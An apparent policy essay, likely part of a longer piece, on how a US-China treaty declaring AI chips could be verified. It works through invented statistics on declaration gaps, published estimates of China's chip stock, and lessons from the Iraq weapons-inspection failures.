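As of December 2026, no known international agreement obliges states to declare their AI chips, the specialised processors that data centres use to train and run large AI models. In August, *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) still treated even a limited deal between the United States and China to declare large training runs as hypothetical. Engineers are still building the tools to check such a deal. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, Amodo asks companies and governments which claims they most want to verify.

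Such an accusation is easy to foresee. Researchers have drafted detailed rules for declaring chips, and others publish estimates of how many China has. If China ever files a declaration, somebody will compare it with one of those estimates and ask about any shortfall. The comparisons with Iraq here are inferences from the earlier cases unless they are attributed to a named source.

### What states would declare

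Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task). They acknowledge that the political will for their draft treaty does not yet exist.

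Each member would have 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Members would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction.

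*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies and other organisations declare in confidence which large clusters of chips, meaning thousands of chips, they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would have to confirm that the owners had described their work accurately, that the work obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters had done nothing else, and that no undeclared clusters existed. If a treaty only limited how much computing power a state could own, inspectors would need to check only for undeclared clusters. An accusation that a state had undeclared clusters would be the same kind of charge that Iraq's accusers made, that its declaration left something out.

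New chips would be easier to account for than old ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because many small data centres can work together as one. But the first inventory would also have to cover chips that people had bought, resold and thrown away for years before anyone had a reason to keep records for an inspector. UNSCOM had the same problem accounting for weapons that Iraq had made in the 1980s.

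### What intelligence agencies would do

Both proposals rely partly on spying. Scher and colleagues would have members look for hidden chips with their own satellites, intercepts and informants, and pass what they learned to the technical body, which would give the United States and China everything it received. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six largely independent ways to detect cheating, along with devices attached to the chips, interviews and whistleblower programmes. A government can spy without the accused state's consent, but Baker and colleagues note that other countries find the results harder to check.

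They suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating. This works better for reassurance than for accusations, because a government that wants to catch its rival may be too ready to believe that the rival is cheating. If American agencies were searching hard and reported nothing, a third country could take some comfort from that.

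When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues recommend starting with a request for clarification. The inspectors could then investigate a particular company or site, ask for more intrusive checks, demand that the accused state temporarily turn off some of its declared chips, or support a partial penalty. They also mention that inspectors could presume a real violation when a state refuses to cooperate, or define the refusal as a procedural violation. Iraq is a strong argument against the presumption, because its obstruction was a real breach but did not reliably indicate what weapons it had.

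Disputes would escalate much faster under the draft treaty. An accused member would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it. Its accuser could then ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. But every member of the executive council would have to approve the inspection. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, which no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may do.

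Any member could also act alone if it had "credible evidence" that somebody was working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty. It could use cyber sabotage or military attacks on chips. Scher and colleagues call these actions a last resort and would have the council review each one, but the consensus rule would apparently let the United States or China block a ruling against itself. They cite UNSCOM's work and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. The 2003 invasion is a more worrying precedent, because American officials thought they had credible evidence then too.

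### A worked account

Suppose American agencies estimate how many AI chips a rival has acquired and how many of those have since failed or been scrapped. The rival then declares 1.05 million chips. All the numbers in the table are invented. The standard error shows roughly how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth.

| Item | Chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 1,200,000 | 100,000 |
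| Failed or scrapped | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Expected in the declaration | 1,140,000 | about 104,000 |
| Declared | 1,050,000 | none |
| Gap | 90,000 | about 104,000 |

If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, they combine like this:

√(100,000² + 30,000²) ≈ 104,000

The gap is smaller than its standard error. If the declaration were complete and the errors followed a bell curve, the agencies would see a gap of 90,000 or more about 19 per cent of the time. Their 95 per cent range for the missing chips would run from minus 115,000 to plus 295,000, where a negative number means that the rival declared more chips than the agencies thought it owned. An official who announced that 90,000 chips were "unaccounted for" would have the arithmetic right but would mislead almost everyone who heard it.

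The account does not show that the rival's declaration is complete either. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s could reach their treaty's limit for a training run in about 1.2 days. A hidden cluster of that size is a tenth of the standard error, so the agencies could hardly ever detect it by subtraction.

The gap could have several innocent explanations. It would disappear if 150,000 chips had failed instead of 60,000. Companies might have resold some abroad. The draft treaty doesn't require groups of up to 16 H100s to be registered, so 6,000 small owners with 15 chips each could lawfully hold all 90,000. Scher and colleagues doubt that many chips would remain in such small groups once states had registered the larger ones, but nobody has counted them.

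If inspectors applied the treaty's rule on broken chips to chips scrapped before the treaty existed, nobody would have certificates for them, and the gap would grow from 90,000 to 150,000. The rival would then be in much the same position as Iraq, which destroyed weapons in the summer of 1991 without inspectors present.

Better sales records would help. Suppose they cut the standard error on acquisitions from 100,000 to 20,000 and the gap stayed at 90,000. The combined error would fall to about 36,000, and a complete declaration would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. The agencies could then be fairly sure that the chips were missing from the list, though not that the rival still had them. The new records might instead show that the rival had bought 1.11 million chips, in which case nothing would be missing.

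The best evidence would be an undeclared building with chips in it. Inspectors could match the chips' serial numbers with the makers' records, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's missile engines. If the serial numbers of a cluster that should have been in the register were missing from it, inspectors would have proved an omission without needing to know the national total to within 100,000 chips.

### How many chips China has

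Real estimates are vaguer than the invented ones. The fullest is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in April 2026. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents, so a chip with half an H100's computing speed counts as half. The table adds a separate estimate of smuggled chips from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The estimators gave most of the ranges a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number.

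| Chips available to China | Estimate by | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | ChinaTalk | about 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Smuggled | Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Made in China | ChinaTalk | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in other countries | ChinaTalk | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
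| Total | ChinaTalk | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The United States has banned exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, which is why smuggling matters so much to the total. Public allegations of diverted or missing chips add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and prosecutors have not yet proved most of them in court. About half come from a single American indictment, which accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. To estimate how many more chips were diverted without being detected, Epoch assumed that investigators had probably found about a quarter of the total, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is a reasonable guess, but rates of 10 per cent and 80 per cent would give very different answers, and Epoch says the evidence cannot settle which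 is nearer.

New information can also change the estimates substantially. When the Supermicro indictment appeared, ChinaTalk raised its median for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. Its total for China also does not account for chips that have burned out.

Three published estimates of smuggling broadly agree, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, made the earliest, for 2024. It drew partly on 132 advertisements for banned chips on Chinese websites, data it called "patchy and likely unreliable". ChinaTalk reused the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method of multiplying the number of sellers by what each sells. Such borrowing is good research practice, and it is openly acknowledged. But an official who said that three studies had "confirmed" the smuggling would repeat Powell's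 mistake about the mobile plants.

The overall total has better support. A colleague of the ChinaTalk analyst made a separate estimate based on how much computing power Chinese AI models need, and arrived at almost the same 2.8 million. Other countries can also check some trade figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs figures can disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but neither they nor the colleague's estimate come from American intelligence.

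Beijing has generally responded to American chip policy by attacking the export controls as an abuse of national security, without saying how many chips China has. It does publish some totals for computing power. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) An H100 performs about one petaflop at 16-bit precision and two at 8-bit, so the Chinese total could mean 1.6 million H100s or 800,000. ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million. An accuser could therefore claim that a million chips were missing, when most of that gap might come from a misunderstanding about units.

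The same problem would affect a count of chips. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules, but by ChinaTalk's figures their combined computing speed equals that of only 224,000 H100s. Rented chips could also mislead an accuser, because the draft treaty would have each country declare the chips on its own territory. China would correctly leave out those its companies rent in Malaysia. An accuser who started from the total of 2.8 million would find a gap of about a million even if every government had been honest.

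China might also omit smuggled chips from its declaration for reasons unrelated to a secret AI project. Selling them is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, but a list of serial numbers would help American prosecutors identify the suppliers. An accusation that the declaration was incomplete would then be correct even though the suspicion of a secret project could still be false, as the suspicion about Iraq was.

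### How chips differ from Iraq's weapons

An accuser would start with records that are outside China's control and much better than those UNSCOM had for chemical bombs. Very few companies make advanced chips: TSMC, in Taiwan, produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, and only two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Nvidia has disclosed that it shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, and Epoch AI used these figures to check its own estimates from Nvidia's revenue.

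Chips made in China are more like Iraq's bombs, in that companies in the accused state hold the production records. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Huawei's output depends on how much foreign memory it has stockpiled or smuggled, and outsiders can only guess that amount.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 90,000 of them would need 63 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and waste heat of a site that size. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to find data centres of about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding groups below 100 could be quite difficult. If the rival spread its 90,000 chips over ninety ordinary buildings, each would need less than a megawatt.

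Chips are small and easy to resell, and nearly all their uses are lawful. A shell full of mustard gas would have been a violation wherever inspectors found it in Iraq, but an undeclared cluster of chips might belong to a weapons laboratory or to a company that translates advertisements and made a mistake on its declaration. A state can show inspectors the chips it has, but it cannot show that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements.

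America's commercial motives would be more suspect than in 2002, because American companies compete with Chinese ones to sell chips and AI services, and a finding that China had cheated could justify tighter export controls. An American accusation could still be true, but other governments, many of which buy from both countries, would be foolish to ignore that commercial interest.

### What would make the charge believable

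If a government wants third countries to believe its accusation, it should publish the full range of its estimate of missing chips, in its analysts' own words, and say which agencies disagreed. In the worked example, it would have to admit that there might be no missing chips. Some British MPs held similar candour against Cameron over Syria in 2013, but he was asking them to consider military action. A government that asks only for an inspection can admit doubt and still make its case, because reasonable suspicion is enough to justify an inspection.

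The accusation should also count each source once. If a court case, a newspaper report and two foreign services all rely on the same smuggler, they count as one source. Other governments could be told this without learning his name, but somebody they trusted would need to have traced the reports back to him. Nobody did this for the governments that received Curveball's story in 2001.

The accuser should properly test innocent explanations for the gap before going public, which the CIA failed to do with Iraq's aluminium tubes. For chips, this would mean checking failure rates, resales, rented chips, small owners and units of measurement. The accuser should publish how much of the gap each could explain. If it had not tried to work this out, third countries would have good reason to assume that the gap was smaller than it looked.

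Inspectors can't tell from a national total where to look, so the accuser needs to name a site. It could say that a particular building contains about 8,000 undeclared chips, which inspectors could check within a day. An empty building would count against the accusation only if the accuser had first said that it would, instead of explaining in advance, as Powell did, why a search might find nothing. An accuser who thinks the chips may have moved should say where to, or accept that an empty building counts against the accusation.

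A neutral body must also be able to clear the accused state. The technical body in the draft treaty might not be able to, because the United States and China could each veto its decisions. If inspectors found nothing in China, Washington could apparently stop the body from formally closing the case. A chip inspectorate would need at least the right to publish its findings without permission from either country, as the IAEA published its findings on Iraq in 2003 without Washington's permission.

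These conditions would also help an honest accuser in the long run. It would take its suspicion to inspectors and publicly withdraw the charge if they found nothing, showing the restraint that rebuilt trust in the earlier Bayesian example.

### Secrets, delay and the standard of proof

An obvious objection is that no great power would accept such inspections. Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues that the difficulties make one another worse. Inspectors need access to check that a state is obeying the rules, but that access reveals how its laboratories work and how fast it could mobilise its computing power. The state therefore restricts what they see, which leaves more doubt. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which reveal more secrets. AI adds to the problem because future systems may extract more from the stored data than current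 ones can.

His example is a treaty about training runs, where inspectors would have to learn something about how the chips were being used. A charge that chips are missing from a list is easier to test. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could count chips and install cameras with existing technology. Baker and colleagues consider lists of data centres much less sensitive than information about their use, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The objection is therefore weaker here, but it still applies, because a building full of undeclared chips might belong to an intelligence agency, and a rival would learn something even from a count of them.

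Delay is a harder problem. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden training run after somebody has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning". The draft treaty gives an accused state five days to answer a first question, and in that time a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the treaty's training limit four times over. Switching off declared chips would not help, because the hidden ones would keep running. A government that feared this might want to attack before the chips had been counted.

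Bush also argued that the threat from Iraq was urgent, and the weapons did not exist. The need for speed is a reason to prepare steps that are quick and reversible. The draft treaty would let foreign officials watch a suspected site and search people and vehicles leaving it while they waited for entry. Ten thousand chips with their racks and cooling would be much harder to remove unseen than a box of papers. These measures would not stop a training run already under way inside, and for a government that expects the result to be catastrophic, that may be decisive. But that government should then have to show that its evidence about the site is good, since a national gap of 90,000 chips does not show that any of them are in a particular building.

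Science alone cannot settle how much proof is enough. Daley recalls that in 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, rather than seismologists' findings. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

Suppose governments agreed to treat a gap in the chip account as suspicious once it exceeded a certain size. The table gives the chance that they would suspect a state that had declared all its chips, and the chance that they would catch one that had hidden 100,000.

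| Error in the account | Gap that triggers suspicion | Honest state suspected | State hiding 100,000 chips caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104,000 | 104,000 | 16% | 48% |
| 104,000 | 209,000 | 2% | 15% |
| 36,000 | 72,000 | 2% | 78% |

With the original error, a lenient rule misses most cheats and a strict one puts about one honest state in six under suspicion. The choice between them is political, and it should depend on whether suspicion leads to a visit or an air strike. Better sales records, as in the bottom row, would help more than any compromise between the two rules.

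Daley suggests that the two sides test their methods together before their positions harden, and that a panel both trust publish its conclusions with uncertainty ranges while keeping sensitive methods secret. He also wants them to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. He concedes that this fails if they do not trust the panel. The arrangement would still make it harder for either government to invent a new standard when making or facing an accusation.

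### A Chinese accusation against the United States

China could make the same charge against the United States, and third countries should judge it in the same way. The arithmetic would support Beijing's charge even less, because the American stock is much larger. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading chip designers have produced about 20 million H100-equivalents in all, which is roughly seven times China's supply. If the United States held 12 million chips and Chinese agencies estimated its purchases with the same proportional accuracy as in the worked example, the standard error would be a million chips. Beijing could then announce an alarming number of missing American chips every year even if the United States were hiding none.

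China would have Nvidia's public sales figures, but American companies would hold the detailed records, just as Huawei holds its own. Records from TSMC's factories in Taiwan would help check both sets, if the company and Taiwan's government agreed to share them. Beijing would have as strong a commercial motive to make an accusation as Washington, and it should have to show that it had not counted chips that American firms had installed abroad.

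A company that keeps information secret for commercial reasons could easily look as if it were hiding chips. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say, probably to protect their customers. A Chinese official who treated their silence as evidence of hidden clusters would be reasoning like the American analysts who treated Iraq's secrecy as evidence of hidden weapons.

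The hardest case would be if China accused the United States of hiding chips in a building that turned out to be a classified American data centre. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring, and their draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. If the United States used its veto to block all visits, that would not prove the building held undeclared chips, but it could then hardly ask other countries to treat a Chinese refusal as proof.
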